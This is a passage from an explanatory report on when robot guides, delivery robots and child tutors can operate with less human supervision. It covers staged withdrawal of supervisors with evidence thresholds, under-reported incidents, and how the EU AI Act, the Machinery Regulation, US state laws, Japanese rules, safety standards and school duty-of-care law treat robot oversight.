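Evidence from one place may also mean little in another. The Pittsburgh guides followed fixed routes and navigated partly by visual markers. In one museum, daylight from large windows kept changing how the markers looked, and the developers had to add new methods for tracking them. Robox could often determine its position at once after getting lost, because its hall had little symmetry. *Sobi* (2021) presents a guide for public places with indoor and outdoor areas, but its 66.6 kilometers of patrols over 16 days were indoors. Before sending it outside without a supervisor, an operator would have to start a new count there.

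### Incidents nobody reports

When the CoBots reached 1,000 kilometers, project leader Manuela Veloso said that they had operated "without a single incident" and had never run over a person's foot. In Carnegie Mellon University's account of the milestone, Joydeep Biswas said that the researchers didn't follow the robots to observe them. He relied on the robots' daily logs. Veloso may well be right, because someone whose foot was run over in a computer science building would probably have complained. But the further a supervisor withdraws, the more the safety record depends on the robots' logs and on whether bystanders report incidents.

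Even a reported incident may not be counted as an injury. A 33-year-old man in Chicago said he tripped over a Serve robot while hurrying for a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. A Serve representative told reporters that "the person simply walked away" with no visible marks, and that the company later processed a claim for him. The company's list of injuries might therefore omit him even though a hospital's would include him.

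If people report only some of the harms, the upper limit after a clean record becomes

3 / (n × share of harms reported)

If only half of serious injuries are reported, a million miles without a reported one could still be consistent with a true rate of up to 6 per million miles, instead of 3. The share of mild harms to young children that gets reported may be tiny. A six-year-old whom a robot wrongly corrects, for example, may not know that anything happened. To count such harms, a school has to listen to a random sample of recordings.

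### Withdrawing a supervisor in stages

These problems are easier to manage if the supervisor withdraws gradually, because each stage can provide evidence for the next. A teacher might first approve each action, then watch the robot in the room, then teach other pupils while staying close enough to be called. Later, a remote assistant could answer calls for help, and eventually staff might only review a sample of sessions afterwards.

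Each of these arrangements already exists. SPARC's teacher approved actions before the robot acted alone, and Winkle and colleagues let the expert take back control. The Pittsburgh guides called a pager, and delivery companies use remote staff. Biswas received a nightly email about what the CoBots had done that day. Restricting where and when a robot works is also common. Hawes and colleagues marked areas that their robots couldn't enter, and staff at the Robox exhibition controlled how many visitors came in.

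The table combines these practices into a sequence. The sequence, the thresholds and the events that reverse a step are proposals that nobody has tested together.

| Step | Evidence needed first | Limits on use | What reverses the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From approving each action to watching | 300 proposals of one type, spread over many users, with none that a reviewer would veto | That type of action only | A harmful action, or an update to the software that chooses actions |
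| From watching to being within call | 300 sessions without a needed intervention, and a stop control that staff have practiced using | The same room, age group and task | A serious failure for which the robot didn't call |
| From being within call to remote assistance | 3,000 sessions without serious harm, pooled across similar sites, and staged emergencies in which the robot called and got help in time | Places where it can stop safely, and users who can walk away or fetch someone | A missed call, repeated long waits, or an injury |
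| From remote assistance to sampled review | 300 randomly chosen recordings without an unreported harm, and calls rare enough for ordinary staff to handle | Tasks where a mistake can wait for the next review | A serious harm, or a harmful pattern in the sample |

The thresholds of 300 and 3,000 rule out rates of harm above roughly 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, respectively. A school that would tolerate more harm should lower them, and one that would tolerate less should raise them. The school should set the thresholds before the trial begins, because a manager who wants to save a supervisor's wages could otherwise pick a fortnight that went well and count it as enough evidence.

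One needed intervention in 300 sessions is enough reason to reverse a step, because it raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6% and the evidence no longer supports the step. The robot would then need 174 more clean sessions to bring the limit back to 1%. If engineers fix the cause, they also change the robot, so the old sessions count for somewhat less. The supervisor can return for a few weeks while the robot stays in use.

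### A museum guide

A guide robot that gives scripted museum tours doesn't need someone to approve each movement, so the museum could begin with an attendant walking beside it. If the attendant never has to step in during 300 tours, which take 15 days at 20 tours a day, the robot probably needs help no more than once in 100 tours, or once every five days. The attendant can then go back to looking after the hall and come when the robot calls for help.

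The museum should keep the robot to one hall, to routes it has already driven and to times when the hall isn't too crowded. The robot would have given 3,000 tours after 150 days. If it has injured no one on those tours and has called for help in staged breakdowns, staff elsewhere in the building could answer its calls. A robot that stops between two display cases can usually wait ten minutes for help, and the Pittsburgh robots are a good precedent for this arrangement.

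If a language model answers visitors' questions, the museum should judge the robot's speech separately from its driving. A robot can complete 3,000 tours safely and still give visitors wrong answers, such as that humans hunted dinosaurs. Staff could review 300 randomly chosen answers before letting it answer unmonitored, and a smaller sample each month afterwards. If the museum rearranged the exhibits, the attendant would have to accompany the robot again because the routes would be new, but the evidence about its answers would still apply.

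Some human work would remain even at the last stage. The robots in Pittsburgh's natural history museum needed new batteries every three months, the main reason that labor and parts cost more than $10,000 a year. The robots were still working reliably when they were removed, after the director who had championed them retired and Mobot ran short of money.

### A tutor of young children

When a robot tutors six-year-olds, the teacher should start by approving every action, then stop requiring approval for one type of action at a time. Encouragement can be the first. In the minute logged in SPARC, the robot made eight proposals. At that rate it could make 300 in about 40 minutes, but they would involve only a few children. Ten proposals with each of 30 children would be better evidence. Before the robot may tell a child that an answer is wrong, the reviewer has to listen to the recordings, because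 if the robot misheard a child, its log would contain the same error.

The teacher would then watch 300 sessions, which takes 75 school days with one robot. If she never has to step in, she could work with other pupils in the same room while the robot displays each answer it hears. A wrong hint once in 100 sessions would be tolerable at this stage, because she can correct it later that day.

Current robots should be used with young children only when a teacher is in the room. A six-year-old may not fetch help when the robot frightens her, or tell anyone afterwards, so calls for help and later reports become unreliable when no adult is near. She may also tell the robot about something at home that an adult needs to hear immediately. Such remarks are too rare in ordinary sessions to test how the robot responds. Adults could read it 300 scripted remarks, but they would not sound or phrase things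 like a frightened child. Remote assistance and recorded samples could still help the teacher notice problems she would otherwise miss, but they should not replace her in the room.

New pupils arrive each September, and their voices are often younger than those the robot learned from. The teacher should go back to watching it for the first few weeks, even if the previous class finished the year without a problem.

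## What laws and standards require of supervisors

Rules may require a school or company to keep a supervisor even when it has good evidence that its robot can work without one. Some laws let a robot work with nobody watching and require no such evidence. The rules differ on whether a person must watch the robot continuously, only be reachable, or do neither. They also differ on who that person must be and whether supervision can be reduced if the robot performs well over time.

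### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI systems mainly by their intended use. It bans a few uses and sets detailed requirements, including human oversight, for others classed as high-risk. The Act therefore requires human oversight of a robot only if the robot's use is high-risk.

The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the robot or specify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses it. For example, the maker of the arithmetic tutor might build in a screen that shows each answer the robot hears, and tell schools to keep a teacher in the room.

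As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The screen might have helped the girl whom the tutor misheard, but a stop button alone would not have.

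Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It doesn't require anyone to watch continuously, so a teacher checking every few minutes might be enough for a low-risk exercise. The article sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

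Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. A classroom assistant who understood the robot well but needed the principal's permission to switch it off would lack that authority.

Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate" with a robot's risks and level of autonomy, so a school can reduce supervision if the robot fails less often and therefore presents less risk. But if the school then gives the robot more autonomy, more oversight may be needed. Article 14 doesn't specify how many sessions without a failure would justify a change, so the school would have to decide and defend its decision to a regulator.

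It is also unclear when oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define this and to decide when an overseer understands a system well enough. One possible test is to stage mistakes. Suppose adults play the pupils, the robot tutor is programmed to make 20 errors, and the teacher catches 18. She has caught 90%, but with so few errors the 95% lower confidence limit on her true detection rate is only 72%. Without a test of this kind, a school could comply on paper by assigning a trained teacher who rarely checks the robot because it rarely fails, and warning her about complacency may not change that.

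### Grading makes a school robot high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists four educational uses as high-risk: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behavior during tests (quoted in Limante, 2026, *AI in Education*).

Robot tutors are most likely to fall under the high-risk category for evaluating learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of tools that are high-risk and tools that aren't. A learning assistant that reports grades, strengths and weaknesses after each unit is high-risk if teachers use the reports to help decide final grades. A pronunciation tool is not high-risk if only the students use its feedback. A learning companion that adapts material for a pupil with dyslexia isn't high-risk either, provided it isn't meant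 for grading or assessment.

The same arithmetic tutor could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on the use its maker sells it for. It is probably not high-risk if sold to give hints during practice, but it is if the maker also sells its reports as a basis for end-of-year grades. A school that starts grading with a robot intended only for practice may take on the provider's legal duties.

Tutors that adapt to the child are harder to classify. Annex III covers the evaluation of learning outcomes even when the purpose is to steer a student's learning. A tutor that moves a child on to harder problems after analyzing two weeks of her answers seems to evaluate outcomes for that purpose. Yet the dyslexia companion in the Commission's example creates personalized learning pathways and is outside the high-risk category. Perhaps it adapts to the pupil's needs without assessing what the pupil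 has learned, but few arithmetic tutors could choose the next problem without such an assessment. The Commission's examples are guidance, so a maker that relies on them takes some legal risk.

A robot that only chats, such as one that plays Nikola Tesla in a history lesson or gives tips on exam nerves, is probably outside all four uses, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it. Yet a bad reply to a frightened student could do more harm than a wrong grade. The Commission justifies the category by AI's potential effect on a person's education and career, which explains the focus on grades and admissions. But that focus makes the Act a poor guide to which robots need an adult nearby.

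Schools must also take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate these robots, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. Under the amending law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they were postponed to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including grading, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if the design has not changed. If a state school counts as a public authority, it could use a grading robot bought in late 2026 for more than three and a half years before Article 14 applies.

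### A robot may detect a frown but not infer frustration

Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Inferring from a smile or a raised voice that someone is happy or angry counts as emotion recognition, but only detecting the smile or raised voice doesn't. Detecting pain or fatigue doesn't count either, because these are physical states.

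A robot tutor in an EU school may therefore detect that a girl is frowning, but it may not conclude from this that she is frustrated and offer her an easier problem. It could offer the easier problem after three wrong answers in a row, because wrong answers aren't biometric data. Using her typing rhythm would be riskier, since the same draft treats keystroke patterns as biometric.

A robot used in medical treatment may qualify for the medical exception, but that exception is narrow under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices and doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or well-being. The safety exception might cover some detection of distress, but it would hardly cover monitoring meant to keep pupils engaged.

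The ban leaves it to adults to read children's expressions, which are often the best sign that a robot tutor has confused a child. The robot may not infer confusion from a child's face, even if software becomes good at it. The Commission doubts that software is good at it now, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. A shopping mall guide robot that infers visitors' moods from their voices is high-risk but not banned, so it will need human oversight under Article 14 from December 2027.

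### A supervisor who may stop the robot but not drive it

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, has more specific rules for mobile robots. It applies from January 20, 2027, and replaces a 2006 directive. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, it also applies in Northern Ireland.

The regulation generally covers machines that have a drive system and at least one moving part, so delivery robots, museum guide robots and a small humanoid fixed to a desk would normally qualify, but a chatbot on a tablet would not. It exempts road vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws and machines specially built for temporary use in research laboratories. A prototype used in a classroom for a term probably doesn't qualify for the laboratory exemption.

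The rules on supervision apply to autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. "Where relevant", such a machine must have a supervisory function. This is defined as remote and non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can send limited orders. The supervisor therefore has to be reachable but does not have to watch all the time.

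The limited orders are to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may give these orders only while they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen. The machine must carry out its own safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. If a supervisor tells a robot to back out of a doorway and a child is standing behind the robot, it must still protect the child.

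An employee who steers a robot along a whole block from a distance does more than the supervisory function allows. Under the regulation, that person is a driver, and separate rules apply to remote control. The machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if an expected signal doesn't arrive within a set time. A delivery company whose staff both answer calls and drive would probably have to meet both sets of rules.

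The supervisor must also receive alerts about dangerous situations, but a robot that mistakes a glass bus shelter for open space will not send one. The regulation partly covers this case by requiring the machine either to work in an enclosed zone or to detect people, animals and obstacles that could create a risk. Failing to detect the glass might therefore count as a design defect, whether or not anyone was supervising.

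The machine must be unable to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. This rule makes sense in a museum, but it could strand a robot on a railroad crossing. A designer might prevent this by having the robot check its connection before crossing.

Even after ten years without an accident, a robot would still have to meet all these requirements, including the supervisory function. The regulation is less strict about updates. A modification counts as substantial only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures. A planned update can therefore fall outside this category even if it changes the robot's behavior enough to make its old safety record unreliable.

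The 2026 Omnibus also changed how the two EU laws fit together. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that AI performing a safety function in a machine will follow the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act's technical rules. The Commission must add equivalents of those rules, including human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. The regulation may therefore apply without them for up to 18 months, though its general safety requirements will be in force. EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. A tutoring robot that grades pupils should still fall under Article 14 of the AI Act for its grading, because that use is high-risk whether or not a machine is involved.

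### Monitoring a delivery robot, or being able to

US states regulate delivery robots as personal delivery devices, and their laws require very different amounts of supervision. Washington's 2019 law requires an employee or agent of the company to control or monitor the robot while it operates. Texas's 2019 law requires only that a human agent be able to monitor or control it. Florida's 2017 law defines the device as one that can operate with or without a person's active control or monitoring. Coco's use of human safety pilots in Miami may therefore have been company policy rather than a state requirement, although local rules could have required them.

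None of the three laws limits the number of robots per operator. In Washington, a company could give one employee 30 video feeds and claim that she was monitoring 30 robots. A court might decide that this isn't monitoring, but the statute doesn't settle the question.

Washington and Florida require liability insurance of at least $100,000, and Texas requires $500,000. If an accident injured nine people, as the one in Estonia reportedly did, $100,000 would come to about $11,000 each. Washington also requires companies to report injuries and more serious property damage to local police within 48 hours. The police wouldn't necessarily hear about accidents that an operator prevented, but that information is needed to judge whether a robot still needs an operator.

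Chicago requires delivery robot companies to hold an Emerging Business Permit and follow pilot terms that two city departments manage together, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*. CBS News reports that the pilot will end after May 2027 unless the City Council acts. About 100 robots from Coco and Serve operate under the pilot, and people who monitor them can step in when complications arise, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. This could mean that the monitors watch continuously or that they wait for an alert.

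Both departments review monthly reports from the companies, the city's transportation department told WBEZ (2026). These reports could give the city enough information to adjust supervision if they include interventions, waits for help and failures that the public discovered. Residents have less information, and a petition asks the city to pause the pilot until it releases data on safety and accessibility. After the two bus-shelter collisions, Government Technology reported that the departments were in contact with both companies to understand what had happened. The May 2027 deadline gives the city some leverage because the companies need the council's approval to continue.

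LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021) let Los Angeles end a permit at any time, after which the operator had ten business days to remove its fleet. That is reasonable for closing a business but far too long for dealing with a dangerous software update. The city's code (American Legal Publishing, 2023) also makes operators meet the insurance and indemnification requirements in their permits.

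Japan has had a national category for small remotely operated vehicles since April 2023. They may be up to 120 centimeters long, 70 wide and 120 high, and may travel at up to 6 kilometers per hour. They largely follow the rules for pedestrians. A company must notify the prefecture's public safety commission before using them but doesn't need a permit. A remote operator must be able to control the vehicle and is responsible for operating it safely. The law sets neither a maximum number of vehicles per operator nor a minimum amount of insurance.

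The speed limit makes the remote operator's job easier. At 6 kilometers per hour, a robot travels 3 meters in the 1.8 seconds an attentive operator might need to respond, compared with 10.5 meters at the Coco 2's top speed. The law also requires an emergency stop button on the vehicle. If a robot knocked somebody down and was reversing toward them, a bystander could stop it without waiting for the remote operator.

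### Standards for stopping, and a robot that falls over

Safety standards fill in engineering details that these laws leave open. They are generally voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that carry people. It requires designers to control the hazard of wrong autonomous decisions, as well as familiar hazards such as crushing and electric shock. Its revision widens the scope to service robots in general.

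UL 3300 applies more directly to the robots in schools and malls, because it covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Like ISO 13482, it is mainly a product standard. A manufacturer can use it to show that a robot is stable or that its battery is unlikely to catch fire, but certification doesn't establish that a child may be alone with the robot or that what the robot teaches is correct.

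Both standards deal with how a robot stops. Engineers distinguish between cutting power at once, bringing the machine to rest before cutting power, and keeping the power on after the machine has stopped. A four-wheeled robot can usually stop in any of these ways, but a humanoid that has to balance may fall on someone if its motors lose power.

A rough calculation shows how hard it could hit. For a stiff, uniform rod that tips over from its base, the speed of the top when it reaches the floor is

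speed = √(3 × gravitational acceleration × height)

For a robot 1.3 meters tall, this gives √(3 × 9.8 × 1.3), or about 6.2 meters per second (14 miles per hour). A humanoid that bends its knees as it falls would land more gently, but a teacher who presses the stop button to protect a six-year-old could still drop the robot on the child.

A robot that actively keeps its balance can fall when its motors switch off. ISO 25785-1, a standard being developed for industrial robots of this kind, is meant to address the problem, but it won't directly settle what a humanoid should do in a classroom. The safe response might be to kneel or sit before the motors switch off. That takes a few seconds, during which the robot would have to keep its arms still and children would have to stay back. The person with the stop button needs to know about this delay before an emergency, so training is part of the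 safety design.

### The duty of care stays with the school

A school's existing duties to its pupils still apply alongside the laws on robots. New York's highest court held in *Mirand v. City of New York* (1994) that schools must supervise their students adequately and are liable for foreseeable injuries that result when they don't. The standard is the care a reasonably prudent parent would take in similar circumstances. A school isn't liable for every accident, but it can't meet the standard just by proving that its robot was working properly.

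The student in that case had tried to report a threat before she was attacked. This matters for a robot like Sally, which was meant to alert administrators when a student mentioned self-harm. An alert gives the school notice that a student may be in danger, so the school would find it harder to argue later that the injury was unforeseeable. If the robot detects more, the staff's legal responsibilities could therefore increase, including those of whoever should have read an alert that arrived late at night.

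English law also limits how far a school can pass its duty to others. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old had suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence, because it had entrusted part of its own teaching and supervision to that contractor.

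A school that hired a company to run robot lessons would be in a similar position if the company's staff were careless. The outcome is less clear if nobody was careless and the robot gave harmful advice. A robot can't be negligent in law, so the family would have to show that a person or an organization was at fault, perhaps the maker for inadequate testing or the school for leaving the child alone. Leaving a six-year-old with a robot that can't fetch help would be easier to criticize than leaving a 17-year-old to practice French with it.

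England also generally limits infant classes, where most children are aged five to seven, to 30 pupils per teacher. A robot tutor doesn't count as a teacher, so a school can't use one to justify a class of 40, even if test scores rise. England's safeguarding guidance tells staff to act immediately on concerns about a child, so a person has to decide what to do when a robot passes on something a child said.

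### Fixed and performance-based duties

| Rule | Must a person watch? | Who is responsible? | Can the duty shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk uses only) | Not continuously; oversight must match the risk | People the deployer assigns | Yes, but with no stated threshold |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No; a supervisor must be reachable | The supervisor of the machine | No; the supervisory function is permanent |
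| Washington | Someone must control or monitor | The company's employee or agent | No |
| Texas | No; someone must be able to | The company's human agent | Already low |
| Florida | No, under the state definition | The company | Already low |
| Chicago pilot | Depends on the pilot terms | The permit holder | The city can revise the terms or let the pilot end |
| Japan | Someone must be able to control the vehicle remotely | The remote operator and the company | No |
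| ISO 13482 and UL 3300 | No; they mainly concern design | The manufacturer | Not applicable |
| Schools in New York and England | Depends on the child and the activity | The school and its staff | With the child's age and the risk, but staff can't hand it to a robot |

A fixed duty, such as a maximum of ten robots per operator, is easy to enforce. An inspector can visit a control room and count the operators and the robots they supervise, without trusting the company's figures. The company can't escape the rule by changing its software so that robots call for help less often. Fixed duties also suit rare and serious harms, since a company may need years of records to show that a robot seldom causes them.

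But a fixed ratio of robots to operators doesn't account for how much help each robot needs. If each robot needs a minute of help every two hours, ten robots take up 5 minutes of an operator's hour. If each needs a minute every 8 minutes, ten robots need 75 minutes of help an hour, more than one person can give. Both fleets would comply with a limit of ten robots per operator, and the company with the better robots would gain nothing under the rule from improving them. A rule that someone must always monitor a robot is also less effective when the robot is very reliable, because the people monitoring it become complacent.

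A performance-based duty sets a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A city could require that operators answer 95% of robots' calls for help within 30 seconds, or that they notice nine out of ten failures in surprise tests. Companies with better robots could then employ fewer operators, while others would have to hire more or run fewer robots. But the company holds most of the data and benefits from favorable numbers. A target for answering calls also doesn't cover robots that should have called for help and didn't.

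For sidewalk robots, the stronger case is for a performance standard that limits how long a robot waits for a supervisor to respond, with independent checks for unreported failures and a cap on robots per supervisor until the company has a track record. Robots need help often enough that the city can measure response times within weeks and tighten the limit if they get worse. A young child's distress is much harder to measure, so the case for a fixed duty, such as requiring an adult to be present, is stronger in the classroom.
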